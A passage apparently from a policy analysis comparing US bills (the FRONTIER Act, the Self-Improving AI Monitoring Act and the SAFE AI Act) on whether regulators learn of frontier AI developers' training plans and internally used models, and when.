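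The lack of a requirement to report training plans matters most for models that a developer uses only internally. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would first learn of such a model from a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, after the developer had begun using it. Incident reports would come even later. A very large developer's verifier might know earlier, since it could see any records it reasonably needed, but it would not have to pass on a training plan that raised no concern.

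Two newer proposals would recover part of this information. One of them, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators request a developer's figures on how much of its AI development it has automated, including work that no human reviewed, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. Evaluators could learn from those figures how fast a company might develop AI, but not what it planned to train.

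The SAFE AI Act goes further. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, CAISI could require a company to state limits on how much its models' capabilities, or the resources it puts into developing them, will grow, and then to stay within those limits. The company would in effect have to disclose how much larger its next models might be, which is close to the first item in the order's reporting requirements but adds a binding limit. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if the new Congress passed it on its first day, this requirement would probably not bind anyone until July 2028.
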